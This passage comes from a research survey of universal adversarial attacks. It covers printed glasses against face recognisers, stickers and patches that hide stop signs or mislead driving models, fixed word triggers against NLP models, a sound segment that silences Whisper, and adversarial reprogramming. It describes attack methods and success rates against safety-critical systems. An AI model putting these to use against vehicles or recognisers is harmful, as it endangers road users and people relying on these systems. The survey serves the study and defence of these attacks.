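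Success depended mainly on how many people the generator had trained on, and less on how many pairs of glasses it made. Training on more people made the frames work better for people outside the training set, just as more base images help a universal perturbation work on new photographs. But when one generator had to work for a large number of people, its patterns became conspicuous and no longer looked like real glasses. Sharif and colleagues avoided this by dividing the people into groups of ten with similar faces and training a separate generator for each group.

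They also printed eyeglass frames for three members of the team, computing each pair from many photographs of its wearer moving their head. The face recognisers failed to identify the wearer in 81% to 100% of video frames. Impersonating a chosen person was harder, succeeding in 70% of video frames on average, and the team often had to try more than one target.

Printing had a much greater effect on transfer. In digital tests, 88% of the attacks computed on one of the larger networks also worked on the other. With printed glasses, only 7% of the video frames that fooled the first network also fooled the second.

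### The dispute over stop signs

Classifiers like Inception-v3 label a whole picture, but a car needs a detector, a network that finds the objects in a scene and draws a box around each. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017), by Lu, Sibai, Fabry and Forsyth, reported that printed stop-sign perturbations could fool the YOLO detector only from certain distances and angles. After a team led by Ivan Evtimov made physical stop signs that fooled classifiers, Lu and colleagues replied in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) that ordinary detectors still found those signs in a variety of conditions.

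Two months later, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, showed that a detector could be fooled after all. A tiny change hid a stop sign from the detector Faster R-CNN in one picture, but hiding it in many views took large, obvious changes to the sign. They computed three patterns for changing the sign and tested them first by pasting them into video frames, then by printing them, sticking them to a real sign and driving past. The table shows how often Faster R-CNN found the sign.

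| Pattern | Pasted into video frames | Printed | Normal sign nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, large changes | 1% | 65% | 58% |
| Second, large changes | 9% | 43% | 48% |
| Third, extreme changes | 3% | 37% | 74% |

All three patterns worked in digital tests, but only the most extreme one made a clear difference after printing. The comparison probably understates the patterns' effect, because the altered signs were 30 inches wide and the normal one was 20, and a detector should find a larger sign more easily.

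Lu and colleagues suggest that tiny perturbations work by accumulating many small numerical effects, while obvious ones work through pattern recognition and so survive changes of view. Results from a simple defence fit this explanation. Halving a picture's resolution and enlarging it again restored detection in all ten pictures with tiny single-image perturbations, but with the first large pattern it raised detections only from 1 to 8 in 110 frames.

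The replies disputed how difficult physical attacks were. Lu and colleagues had little success with patterns confined to part of a sign, but *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017) reported stickers that fooled YOLO and transferred to Faster R-CNN. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues gave fuller results in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018). YOLO missed a stop sign bearing two rectangular stickers in 85.0% of video frames indoors and 63.5% outdoors. A poster covering the whole sign raised those rates to 85.6% and 72.5%.

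This shows that stickers can hide a sign in most frames, but the stickers were large. *REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2022) compares their size to two patches of 10 × 20 inches. Two such patches would cover about 37% of a 36-inch stop sign, a common size. The replies refute the idea that detectors are safe, but they don't contradict Lu and colleagues' finding that a pattern has to be large and visible to work across views.

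### Size that sharing forces and size that the rules allow

A conspicuous patch is poor evidence that an attack must make conspicuous changes to work on many inputs. If nothing penalises strong colours, an optimiser will use them even if weaker ones would work. To find out how large the changes need to be, an experiment has to limit or penalise their size.

Lu and colleagues did this for stop signs by adding a penalty on the ℓ2 distance from a normal sign. The penalty changed the patterns a great deal but did not make them small. This suggests that large changes to the sign were necessary, although a better optimiser might have found smaller ones. Poor optimisation also made early universal perturbations look much weaker than they could have been.

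Their less well-known experiment with faces is more informative. They computed one perturbation from 60 video frames of a face and tested it on 20 frames from another video of the same face. A small perturbation hid the face in all 60 original frames, but the detector still found it in 16 of the 20 new ones. A large perturbation hid it in all 60 original frames and in 19 of the 20 new ones.

A small perturbation was enough for 60 known views, but unfamiliar views required a large one. Fort's multi-attacks likewise fitted a list of known images without working on others. The face experiment had only one test video, but if the result holds more widely, a pattern's size depends more on whether it must work on new views than on how many views it was computed from.

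Allowing impossible colours raised the success rate of Karmon and colleagues' universal patches from 74.1% to 89%, with no change in area. Brown and colleagues disguised a patch as a tie-dye pattern, which restricted its colours. As Karmon and colleagues read the results, the disguised patch had to cover about 35% of the picture to match the 90% success rate of an ordinary patch covering 10%. An attacker can thus make up for restricted colours with more area. A patch's size includes both its area and its contrast, so comparing only one of them can be misleading.

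### Photographed signs

Researchers usually test patches digitally because printing them is slow and expensive. Simple digital tests make patches look much more effective than they are. Hingun and colleagues built a more realistic test from 14,651 traffic signs in street photographs from around the world. They worked out the camera angle and lighting for each sign, so a program can draw a patch on the sign as the patch would appear in that photograph.

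They compared this with a simpler test, common in earlier work, that pastes a clean drawing of a sign onto random backgrounds. The attacker knew the detector and computed one patch for each type of sign. A patch succeeded if the detector missed or mislabelled a sign it had recognised without the patch. The table shows averages over three ordinary detectors.

| Patch | Drawn signs | Photographed signs |
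|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 inches | 72.9% | 35.4% |
| 10 × 20 inches | 84.0% | 49.1% |
| Two of 10 × 20 inches | 98.7% | 83.9% |

Small patches succeed about half as often in the realistic test on photographed signs as in the simple test, while the success rate of the largest patches falls by about 15 percentage points. Existing patch attacks fail on most signs only at the two smaller sizes, although Hingun and colleagues draw that conclusion about patch attacks in general. The simple test is also a poor guide to which signs are most at risk, since its ranking of sign types had no clear relation to the ranking from the realistic test.

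Lighting had more effect than camera angle. When Hingun and colleagues left out the realistic lighting, the attack's success rate rose by 23 points on one detector and 14 on another. Their lighting model multiplies the patch's colours by a contrast factor that cannot exceed 1, then changes the brightness. The patch therefore has less contrast on a dull or shaded sign, and part of the gap between the two tests comes from this smaller perturbation.

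The same study compares shared and individual patches of equal area. On adversarially trained detectors, a separate 10 × 10 inch patch for each sign succeeded more often than one patch for all signs of a type. The success rate rose from 5.1% to 16.0% on Faster R-CNN, from 17.7% to 28.2% on YOLOF and from 0.1% to 2.7% on DINO, a detector that shares its name with the self-supervised training method. Sharing a patch therefore makes the attack less successful even when pixel changes have no limit. However, these detectors resist most patches of either kind, and Hingun and colleagues did not report the same comparison for ordinary detectors.

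Their attacks may also have been weaker than necessary. They computed each patch from 50 photographs, and from only five in a version of the test with 100 sign types, to keep enough for testing. They acknowledge that an attacker might benefit from more. No one printed these patches, but the researchers checked their rendering against 44 photographs of real signs with patches on them (11 signs in four scenes each).

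### Commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed adversarial signs consistently fooled one commercial car system in real driving conditions. A broader test by Wang, Xie and colleagues, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), suggests that this result was not typical. They tried three published attacks, which use stickers to hide stop signs and speed-limit signs from detectors, on four popular cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. Because the cars' software is secret, they computed the stickers on two public detectors and relied on the attacks transferring to the cars.

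Of 30 combinations of attack, public detector, car and sign type, 28 failed in every run. The other two succeeded in all three runs, both against the stop-sign function of the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' transfer tests. Success on research models did not predict success on these cars. An attack with a reported transfer rate of 89.8% failed on every car, while one of the two successes came from an attack with a reported rate of 18.9%.

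Wang and colleagues propose that the cars' memory is a major reason. Three of the four cars kept a sign in memory for at least a minute after the researchers hid it, and dropped it only when the car passed its position. A sticker that hides a sign from such a car has to work at every moment when the car could detect it, because a single detection defeats the attack.

Suppose a sticker hides a sign 90% of the time, and the car gets 20 independent chances to see it. If the car remembers a sign once it detects it, the sticker must work all 20 times, which has a probability of 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The same memory makes a fake sign more effective. If the car mistakes it for a real one only 10% of the time, the probability of at least one mistake in 20 chances is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Real chances are not independent, because successive camera frames resemble one another, but more chances still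 make a sign harder to hide and easier to fake. When Wang and colleagues recalculated published results to account for this memory, the success rates of some attacks fell from between 50% and 90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the detector.

Expectation over transformation averages over views, which doesn't fit well when an attack must succeed from every view. That is a much stronger shared constraint than succeeding from most views. An attack can have a high average and still fail along one short stretch of road, which is enough for the car to store the sign.

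But memory cannot explain all the failures. All six attacks on the car without a memory for stop signs failed, and the only car that the attacks fooled had such a memory. Poor transfer from the public detectors to the cars' own software probably explains much of the gap. An attacker with access to that software might do considerably better.

### Driving models that interpret whole scenes

Some newer driving systems use one network, with no separate sign detector, that takes the camera picture and either outputs steering and speed or describes the scene in words and recommends an action. In *UniAda*, Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2024) attacked three networks that control a car directly. For each of 14 driving videos, they computed one faint perturbation covering the whole picture, intended to disturb both steering and acceleration.

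They report steering errors above 3.5 degrees on 96.3% of images. The average error ranged from 3.5 degrees on one network to 29.2 on another. These perturbations are hard for people to see even though they work on a whole video, but the attacker adds them directly to the camera's output, so they don't have to survive printing or a change of angle. They also have to work only within one driving video, much as the small face perturbation worked on the frames it was computed from.

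A roadside patch has to keep working as the car approaches. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* tested such patches on three vision-language models, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD. In one scenario, the patch replaced an advertisement on a bus shelter near a pedestrian crossing and was meant to make the model recommend accelerating or maintaining speed while someone was crossing. In the other, a patch on a motorway billboard was meant to make the model recommend turning towards a barrier.

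During the critical period, patches succeeded on 78.5% to 89.1% of video frames when tested on the model they were made for, and on 64.7% to 79.4% when tested on the other two. The study also reports transfer rates of 73% to 91%, but these are relative to success on the original model, so they are higher than the share of frames on which a transferred patch works. Dolphins and LeapVAD behaved most alike, which the researchers attribute to their similar CLIP-based image encoders.

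The bus-shelter patch covers only 5% to 7% of the picture's width at the decision point and leaves the pedestrian in full view. Brown and colleagues had expected a toaster patch to make a detector report a toaster in one place without affecting the rest of the scene. The effect is less confined in a model that gives one recommendation for the whole scene, because a patch in one part of the picture can change how the car responds to something in another part.

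All of these tests took place in CARLA, a driving simulator, with no printed patch or real camera. Succeeding in most frames is harder than succeeding in a single picture, but a simulated billboard still lacks the printing errors and much of the variation in lighting that weakened patches on photographed signs.

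## Does the recognisable look come from sharing?

Universal perturbations and patches aimed at a class often contain pieces of that class, such as bird heads, fur or a golf ball's dimples. Per-image perturbations computed on the same ordinary networks usually look like noise. Perhaps a pattern has to mean something to work on every photograph, since pictures of birds have a bird's appearance in common. Or perhaps sharing favours any pattern that a network responds to in every image, and some of these happen to look like recognisable things. If so, there should also be patterns that work on nearly every input and mean nothing to people.

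### What follows from working everywhere

Park and colleagues sketch an argument for why universal perturbations survive being shifted. Let T shift a picture so that whatever leaves one edge returns at the opposite one, and let T⁻¹ undo that shift. Suppose δ is a universal perturbation that makes the network output "bird".

1. A shifted photograph T(x) is still an ordinary photograph, so δ works on it, and the network labels T(x) + δ a bird.
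2. Shifting a picture does not change the network's answer, so it also labels T⁻¹(T(x) + δ) a bird.
3. Shifting a sum is the same as shifting its parts, so T⁻¹(T(x) + δ) = x + T⁻¹(δ).
4. The shifted perturbation T⁻¹(δ) therefore works on x, and x could be almost any photograph.

The argument fails at step 1 for a per-image perturbation, because nothing requires it to work on T(x).

Steps 1 and 2 hold only approximately. Suppose δ succeeds on a share ρ of photographs, and a shift changes the network's answer on a share c of the perturbed photographs. The shifted perturbation then succeeds on a share of at least ρ − c. In tests by Park and colleagues, universal perturbations lost part of their effect when shifted, so either the network or the collection of photographs is not fully invariant to shifts. For example, most photographs have their subject near the middle, and a shift moves it away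 from there.

The same steps apply to any change that leaves photographs looking like ordinary photographs and doesn't alter the network's predictions, provided that changing a sum gives the same result as changing each part and then adding them. A mirrored bird head should work about as well as the original, but an upside-down one might not, because few photographs are upside down. These conditions hold only approximately. For example, if doubling a picture's contrast never affected the predictions, half of δ would work as well as δ, as would a quarter, and so on toward zero.

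This explains why universal perturbations tolerate shifts, but not why they look like birds. If a meaningless speckle fooled the network on every photograph, its shifted copies would too. Park and colleagues computed perturbations on many altered copies of one photograph and saw fainter versions of the same recognisable patterns, so at least some of the look doesn't depend on sharing among unrelated pictures. A plausible reason is that gradients from the altered copies agree only on patterns that don't depend on exact alignment with the photograph's pixels, and averaging cancels the rest. Park and colleagues judged these patterns by eye and give no numbers for them.

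They also trained a network on the 60 finer labels behind their ten broad classes and computed a universal perturbation targeting each of six kinds of bird. One contained the outline of a chicken and another the neck of an ostrich, so the pattern can match the label quite closely. The published pictures are probably clearer than most, though, because Park and colleagues hand-picked the full ImageNet classes with the clearest patterns. On CIFAR-10, the optimisation occasionally failed for "bird" and "cat" and produced perturbations with no recognisable content.

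### Recognisable changes to a single image

A perturbation made for one picture can also be recognisable if it was computed on an adversarially trained network. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) tested this on people in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. They computed per-image perturbations on an ordinary ResNet-50 and three adversarially trained ones, with an ℓ2 budget of 30, five times that of Park and colleagues. Volunteers saw each perturbed picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of nine animal categories.

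With perturbations from the better adversarially trained networks, people chose the attacker's target 60% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing. Perturbations of the same size from the ordinary network did not move people towards the target, and neither did blending in a real photograph of the target class up to the same size limit, much as a photograph of a toaster did worse than the toaster patch. The size of the change therefore cannot explain the effect. When Gaziv and colleagues started from random noise instead of a photograph, people chose the target 70% of the time, although for some classes the pictures were often unconvincing.

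Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, explain why the recognisable look depends on the network. Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to small pixel changes, which people also ignore, so the features it can still use are closer to the ones people use. An attack follows the network's gradient, which highlights visible parts of the picture much more clearly in adversarially trained networks than in ordinary ones.

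A recognisable perturbation is therefore not proof of sharing. Sharing and adversarial training must also select different patterns, because the faint bird heads from an ordinary network had no effect on an adversarially trained one at any strength.

### Patterns with no class content

Film and game studios use procedural noise, textures generated by a short formula, to draw things such as marble and clouds. Co, de Maupeou and colleagues noticed that some universal perturbations look like these textures and tried the textures themselves as attacks (*Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, 2018). They drew 1,000 patterns at random from each of two families, Perlin and Gabor noise, and added each pattern to 5,000 ImageNet photographs with an ℓ∞ budget of 16. Each family has four parameters, which they set without using any information about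 the networks.

Inception-v3 mislabelled 57.7% of photographs with the median Perlin pattern, 49.1% with the median Gabor pattern and 27.0% with random pixel noise of the same size. These rates include photographs that the network already gets wrong without any perturbation. The table gives both figures for a single Perlin pattern.

| Network | Errors on clean photographs | Errors with the pattern |
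|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 29.4% | 86.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 25.9% | 77.4% |
| Inception-v3 | 22.3% | 73.2% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 20.1% | 58.2% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, adversarially trained | 20.1% | 45.9% |

Most of the patterns do not push photographs towards any particular class. For about 80% of the Perlin patterns, the most common wrong label covered at most 10% of the photographs. One exception was the best Gabor pattern on Inception-v3, which caused errors on 61.8% of photographs. Of those errors, 37.8% were "window screen", which a fine regular pattern resembles. Another Gabor pattern caused errors on 58.9% of photographs, but its most common wrong label, "quilt", accounted for only 6.0% of those errors. A pattern can therefore fool a network on most photographs without resembling anything in particular.

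Co and colleagues think the patterns disturb simple features, such as stripes and edges, that the early layers of all these networks detect. This agrees with what Khrulkov and Oseledets found when they attacked early layers directly. The experiment is limited as evidence about sharing, partly because its budget was larger than the usual 10. Any error also counted as success, so the patterns did not have to contain evidence for a particular class. Targeted attacks might still require meaningful patterns.

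### Fine detail

In their steganography paper, Zhang and colleagues filtered universal perturbations to keep only high frequencies (a picture's edges and fine texture) and remove low ones (its broad patches of colour). The filter lowered the fooling rate on VGG-19 from 94.4% to 90.1%. Across five networks, the drop ranged from 0.3 to 8.3 percentage points. Forcing the perturbations to be smooth lowered the rate much more, and the researchers concluded that universal perturbations that fool most images are strictly high-frequency. According to earlier work they cite, per-image perturbations are not limited to high frequencies.

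They also built hybrid pictures from the fine detail of one photograph and the broad patches of another. People mostly see the photograph that supplied the broad patches. At one filter setting, VGG-19 correctly classified 23.1% of photographs from the fine detail alone and 16.1% from the broad patches alone, so neither was much easier to classify. It gave the hybrids the label of the fine-detail photograph 16.0% of the time and the label of the broad-patch photograph 0.9% of the time.

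Sharing may push an attack towards fine detail. A universal perturbation has to stand out from any photograph it is added to, and photographs consist mostly of broad, smooth areas. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of this idea with hidden pictures. They dimmed a secret picture to a tenth of its brightness, added it to another photograph and trained a decoder to recover it. The decoder worked on the dimmed picture alone but failed when the photograph was present. Networks trained to hide pictures in arbitrary photographs learned to encode them as fine texture instead.

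Differences between the classes of the original photographs fit this account. When the target was "red panda", the attack succeeded on about 40% of photographs in the most resistant classes, which had repeated fine patterns such as a peacock's feathers. It succeeded on all photographs in the least resistant classes, which had plain surfaces such as a white washbasin. Zhang and colleagues also report a cosine similarity of 0.68 between rankings of the 1,000 classes by attack success and by frequency content. This is weak evidence, because two unrelated rankings of this kind have a cosine similarity of about 0.75 unless the average rank is subtracted first.

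However, fine detail can also carry meaning, as a golf ball's dimples and the outline of a bird's head do. Zhang and colleagues' survey shows perturbations for several networks in which a person can make out a sea lion, the target class. If sharing favours patterns that stand out from photographs in general, some of those patterns will resemble the target and others will look like woven cloth.

### Words

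An attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount, so a universal attack on text usually adds a few fixed words to every input. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, called these additions triggers. They found triggers by swapping words to lower the average loss over batches of texts, much as an attacker changes pixels to find a targeted universal perturbation. The trigger's length takes the place of the perturbation budget.

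One target was a network that judges whether film reviews are positive. Putting "zoning tapping fiennes" in front of positive reviews lowered its accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. A one-word trigger lowered it to 46%, and a ten-word trigger to 13%. These triggers look meaningless partly because Wallace and colleagues banned words that express an opinion. Without the ban, the search could have returned a meaningful universal trigger, such as "amazing" to make negative reviews look positive.

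The search algorithm also helps make triggers unreadable. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) attributes the unreadable phrases to updating each word separately, and notes that later work improved on this by generating a trigger's words together. Finding an unreadable trigger therefore doesn't prove that readable ones can't work.

The clearest results come from SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. For each pair, a network has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither. Wallace and colleagues added the same word to the start of the second sentence in every pair. The table shows how often one network, called DA, still recognised entailment.

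| Word added | How the researchers found it | Accuracy on entailment |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 89.5% |
| nobody | Gradient-guided search | 0.15% |
| championship | Gradient-guided search | 0.06% |
| no | Word counts | 2.3% |
| tv | Word counts | 1.5% |
| naked | Word counts | 3.8% |

With "nobody", the network labelled 99.43% of the entailment pairs as contradictions. This makes some sense, since "nobody" often does reverse a sentence, but that explanation doesn't apply to "tv". The bottom three words come from a simple statistic of the training data, pointwise mutual information, defined as log[P(word, label) / (P(word) · P(label))]. It is high when a word appears with a label more often than chance would predict, and "nobody" has the highest value of all words for contradiction. The network had learned that certain words signal a contradiction whatever the first sentence is, and anyone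 could find those words by counting, without access to the network.

A shortcut in the data should affect every network trained on that data, and this one did. The word "nobody" reduced a third network's accuracy on entailment from 90.9% to 0.5%, although the search had never used that network.

Word counts explain less in reading comprehension, where a network has to pick the answer to a question from a paragraph. A ten-word trigger containing "new york" made one network give that answer to 46.7% of "where" questions. When Wallace and colleagues replaced "new york" with "los angeles" and kept the other words, the rate rose to 49.2%, so the surrounding words accounted for much of the effect. Some of those words often appear next to answers of the right type, but others never do. Triggers assembled from the highest-scoring words worked only slightly better than the answer alone. The network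 also relied heavily on the type of question. When the researchers cut every question down to its question word, the triggers for "who", "when" and "where" succeeded every time.

### Sound and captions

Whisper, OpenAI's family of speech recognisers, writes a transcript one token at a time and stops when it produces an end-of-text marker. In *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) looked for a sound that makes it produce this marker immediately. For each of eight Whisper models, they computed a single 0.64-second segment, quieter than normal speech, to play before any recording.

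The segments produced empty transcripts for 97.8% to 99.7% of recordings that the researchers had not used to compute them. The average transcript shrank from about 18 words to less than one. Random audio of the same length had no effect. The segment's energy is spread fairly evenly over all frequencies, so it probably sounds like static.

This targeted attack is both reliable and meaningless, which resolves the doubt left by the procedural patterns. The segment is meaningless because no sound in the world corresponds to the end of a transcript, whereas a pattern that produces the label "bird" may resemble a bird.

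The attack also overrides the speech, much as a universal perturbation overrides a photograph. Raina and colleagues used the length of the gradient to measure how strongly the first token depends on each part of the audio. When the attack worked on the smallest multilingual model, the length was 835 for the attack segment and 4.8 for the speech. When it failed, the values were 101 for the segment and 192 for the speech. The attack failed mostly on long recordings.

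Unlike the word "nobody", these segments exploit something particular to one network. Each model represents the end marker differently, and Raina and colleagues think a segment is unlikely to silence a Whisper model it was not computed on. A segment can also fail on its own model when the task changes. When the task was translation, segments computed for transcription silenced the smallest multilingual model on 99.9% of French recordings, but the medium-sized model on only 10.5%.

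In *CaptionFool*, Parekh (2026) made the captioning model BLIP describe any picture with a chosen word. The attack changes the same 7 of 577 small tiles in every picture, about 1.2% of the area. Parekh computed the tiles from 20 photographs and tested them on 50 from a different collection. The table shows the range over eleven harmless target words.

| Tiles changed | Success on new photographs |
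|---|---|
| 3 | 10–80% |
| 5 | 62–96% |
| 7 | 86–100% |

With seven tiles, the attack's average success rate was 95% to 96% for offensive words and slang. Among the harmless words, it succeeded on 94% of photographs for both "eschew" and "embonpoint", which are hard to picture, compared with 92% for "balloon" and 98% for "bottle". The attack evidently doesn't need a target that looks like anything. However, Parekh attacked only BLIP, with full access to its weights.

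### How a shortcut makes sharing free

Tsipras and colleagues study adversarial training with a simple mathematical model that also shows how a universal exploit can be small, reliable and meaningless. The label y is +1 or −1. Each input has one clear feature, which equals y 95% of the time, and d faint features. Each faint feature is a random number with a mean of ηy, where η is small, and a standard deviation of 1.

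With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single faint feature has the same sign as the label only 51.2% of the time, so it is almost useless on its own. The average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained only for accuracy will therefore rely on the average and mostly ignore the clear feature.

Suppose an attacker now subtracts 0.06 from every faint feature. For inputs with y = +1, the mean of the average moves from 0.03 to −0.03, and a classifier that uses the average is wrong 99.9% of the time. Each feature moves by only 6% of its natural variation, which is too little to notice, so the perturbation has no visible content. As with the linear model that separated handwritten 3s from 7s, the same subtraction works on every input with that label, whatever else the input contains. Requiring one perturbation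 to work on a million inputs therefore makes the attack no harder here, and does not push the optimiser towards anything more meaningful.

An adversarially trained classifier in this model uses the clear feature and is right 95% of the time. To fool it, an attacker has to change that feature by more than 1, which moves it from one class's typical value past the midpoint towards the other's. That change is large and easy to interpret, even when the attacker targets only one input. In this model, the exploit's appearance depends on which features the classifier uses, not on how many inputs share the exploit.

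Real networks also have shortcuts that depend on the rest of the input, and universal attacks cannot use those. Wallace and colleagues found hardly any words that make networks mistake contradictions for entailments. Their best words lowered accuracy on contradictions by only 8 to 19 points on average, depending on the network, compared with about 90 points on entailment. They suspect that networks infer entailment from a different cue, how many words the two sentences share. That is as much a shortcut as "nobody", and an attacker who can rewrite each sentence separately could exploit it. A fixed word can't, because it does not increase the overlap with a first sentence that changes every time.

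## What carries over to the training of weights

A perturbation shared by thousands of photographs fails more often than one made for a single photograph under the same size limit. Ordinary training requires one set of weights to work on a million photographs or more. This comparison may suggest, but does not establish, that whatever training exploits is milder still.

No one seems to have used universal perturbations to argue this in print. Park and colleagues provide the premise that universality is a constraint, but they study perturbations, not training. The inference is still worth testing because the two problems are mathematically very close.

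"Exploit" means something slightly different in training, because an attacker wants a wrong answer, while training lowers the loss on answers that someone has labelled as right. Here it means a way of getting a low loss or a high reward that the developers did not intend. The networks that treated the word "nobody" as proof of a contradiction had learned one such exploit, and memorising the training labels one by one would be another.

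### A shared perturbation is a change of bias

The first layer of a simple network multiplies the input x by a matrix of weights W and adds a list of numbers b, called biases. Adding a perturbation δ to the input gives

W(x + δ) + b = Wx + (b + Wδ).

Adding the same perturbation δ to every input has the same effect as leaving the inputs alone and changing the first layer's biases from b to b + Wδ, where W is that layer's weight matrix. Later layers receive only the first layer's output, so the predictions are identical too. Training also adjusts biases, so a universal perturbation is a restricted form of weight training. It changes only the biases of one layer, and only by amounts that some δ within the budget can produce. Per-image perturbations are not a form of weight training, because the biases would have to change with every image.

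Convolutional networks complicate this a little. A convolutional layer normally has one bias per filter, which applies at every position. Filtering δ gives different values at different positions, so a universal perturbation corresponds to biases that vary across the picture. ResNet-50's first layer has 64 filters and 112 × 112 positions, so the 150,528 colour values in δ determine 802,816 separate biases, which don't exist in ordinary training. A universal perturbation is equivalent to a change in the ordinary biases only when δ is a uniform tint, which shifts each filter's output by the same amount everywhere except at the edges.

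The match is much closer for vision transformers. ViT-B/16 cuts a picture into 196 tiles, turns the 768 colour values in each tile into 768 new numbers, and adds a learned list of 768 numbers that marks the tile's position. Adding δ to every picture has the same effect as changing these learned lists. The lists contain 196 × 768 = 150,528 numbers in total, as many as the picture has colour values. If different tiles always produce different numbers, every change to the lists corresponds to exactly one perturbation.

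The equivalence is only approximate if the attacker clips colours to the valid range, because clipping changes δ in very dark and very bright places. A patch also hides the pixels underneath it, so in a simple network, pasting one at a fixed position is like setting the first-layer weights for those pixels to zero and changing the biases.

The inference is therefore partly wrong, because a training program that can adjust these biases can reach every solution that a universal attack can reach, and many more. Some settings of the weights make the network classify nearly every photograph as a sea lion, however many it processes. Sharing weights across a dataset can't make the available exploits milder than universal perturbations, although it may affect which exploits training finds.

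### One pattern trained to do a new task

Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, trained an input pattern the way developers normally train weights. They took networks that classify ImageNet photographs, kept the weights fixed, and looked for one pattern that would make each network do a different task.

One task was to count the squares, from one to ten, in a small image placed at the center of the picture, with the pattern filling the frame around it. The first ten ImageNet labels stood for the ten possible counts, so "ostrich" meant ten squares. Gradient descent adjusted the pattern to make the correct label more likely, averaged over many examples. Elsayed and colleagues remark that the pattern "is equivalent simply to a first layer bias". The table shows accuracy on new images for six networks, each with its own pattern.

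| Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Counting squares | 97.6–100% |
| MNIST digits | 95.0–97.5% |
| MNIST digits with shuffled pixels | 96.8–97.2% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 58.6–69.1% |
| MNIST digits, networks with random weights | 10.3–93.3% |

A linear model could not do any of this, because the frame would change each score by the same amount whatever the small image contained. The frame could favour the answer "ten" for every image, but it could not make the model count.

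A deep network can count because its units act partly as switches. A typical unit outputs max(0, w · x + b). If w · x is 3 for one picture and −1 for another, raising b from 0 to 2 raises the first picture's output from 3 to 5 and the second's from 0 to 1. The same change in bias can therefore affect pictures differently, and later layers can use the difference.

The patterns generalised beyond the digits they were trained on, since accuracy on new MNIST digits was within a percentage point of accuracy on the training digits. Shuffling the pixels barely changed accuracy, so the digits' resemblance to ordinary photographs does not explain the success. Five of the six networks with random weights stayed below 46%, which suggests that the patterns mostly used what the networks had learned in training. But random networks may be harder to optimise through, and Elsayed and colleagues could not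 separate the two explanations. An adversarially trained Inception-v3 still reached 97.5% on MNIST, so adversarial training gave little protection.

Researchers now use the same technique to adapt networks to new tasks and call it visual prompting. *Prompt-based Adaptation in Large-scale Vision Models* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) surveys the field of related methods. In *Exploring Visual Prompts for Adapting Large-Scale Models*, Bahng, Jahanian and colleagues (2022) trained a frame 30 pixels wide for each of twelve image collections. Each frame has 2 × 3 × 30 × (224 + 224 − 60) = 69,840 adjustable numbers. They compared training the frame with training a new final layer and with retraining all the weights. The table shows the average accuracy of each method.

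| Network | Frame only | New final layer | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 25.7% | 72.5% | 84.3% |
| CLIP | 78.2% | 83.1% | 86.9% |

CLIP got 54.2% without a frame, so adding one shared pattern closed most of the gap to full retraining. ResNet-50's result is much worse partly because Bahng and colleagues assigned its labels to the new classes arbitrarily. In a small test with cats and dogs, a frame reached 100% when the network's label for a breed of dog stood for "dog", and 62.5% when they swapped the labels. CLIP doesn't have this problem because it compares pictures with written labels.

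The number of adjustable values predicts accuracy poorly in these results. On CIFAR-10, a new final layer for ResNet-50 has 20,490 weights and biases, less than a third as many values as the frame, yet it reached 87.7% accuracy while the frame reached 54.5%. On CLIP, the frame overlaps only the 24 outermost of 49 tiles, and the network turns each tile into 768 numbers, so the frame's 69,840 colour values act through at most 18,432 numbers. The frame still raised accuracy on photographs of house numbers from 5.1% to 88.4%, compared with 65.4% for a new final layer.

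Bahng and colleagues also found that the frame tended to help less on collections with more varied pictures, which they attribute to using one pattern for all the pictures. However, the frame also helped more on collections unlike ImageNet, and with only twelve collections it is hard to tell these effects apart.

In one case, the restriction to a frame was an advantage. Bahng and colleagues adapted CLIP to detect tumours in tissue samples and tested it on samples from other hospitals. The frame scored 89.8%, a new final layer 84.9% and full retraining 83.3%. The researchers suggest that frozen weights give the model less opportunity to pick up accidental cues, such as the look of one hospital's slides. Averaged over three such tests, however, the frame came last, with 58.1% against 62.6% and 61.6% for the other two methods. The tumour result is therefore an example of how greater freedom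 can lead to worse shortcuts, but it does not establish a general rule.

### What weights can do that one pattern cannot

The most important difference between the two problems is that a universal perturbation adds the same Wδ to the first layer for every input, whereas changing the weights by ΔW adds ΔW · x, which depends on the input. For instance, if a row of ΔW is orthogonal to most photographs, it changes only the network's response to the rest. A fixed δ can affect inputs differently only through the network's nonlinearities.

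Those switches let an attacker do a good deal, as the counting experiment shows, but with trade-offs. The perturbation that had to fool a network on five classes of CIFAR-100 and spare the other 95 was less effective on the five and still damaged the others. Fort's multi-attacks gave each picture its own label, but their size was not limited and they did not have to work on new pictures.

Wallace and colleagues suspected that their networks inferred entailment from the words two sentences share. Having to work on many inputs prevents a universal trigger from exploiting this shortcut, because its words are fixed, but a single set of weights can contain the shortcut and apply it to every pair of sentences.

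A universal perturbation has to be a single exploit that works on nearly every input, whereas training can put many exploits into the same weights, each for one kind of input. A large dataset then constrains the weights as a whole, but each exploit only has to work on its own small part of the data. So some of what makes universal attacks weaker than per-image attacks has no counterpart in training.

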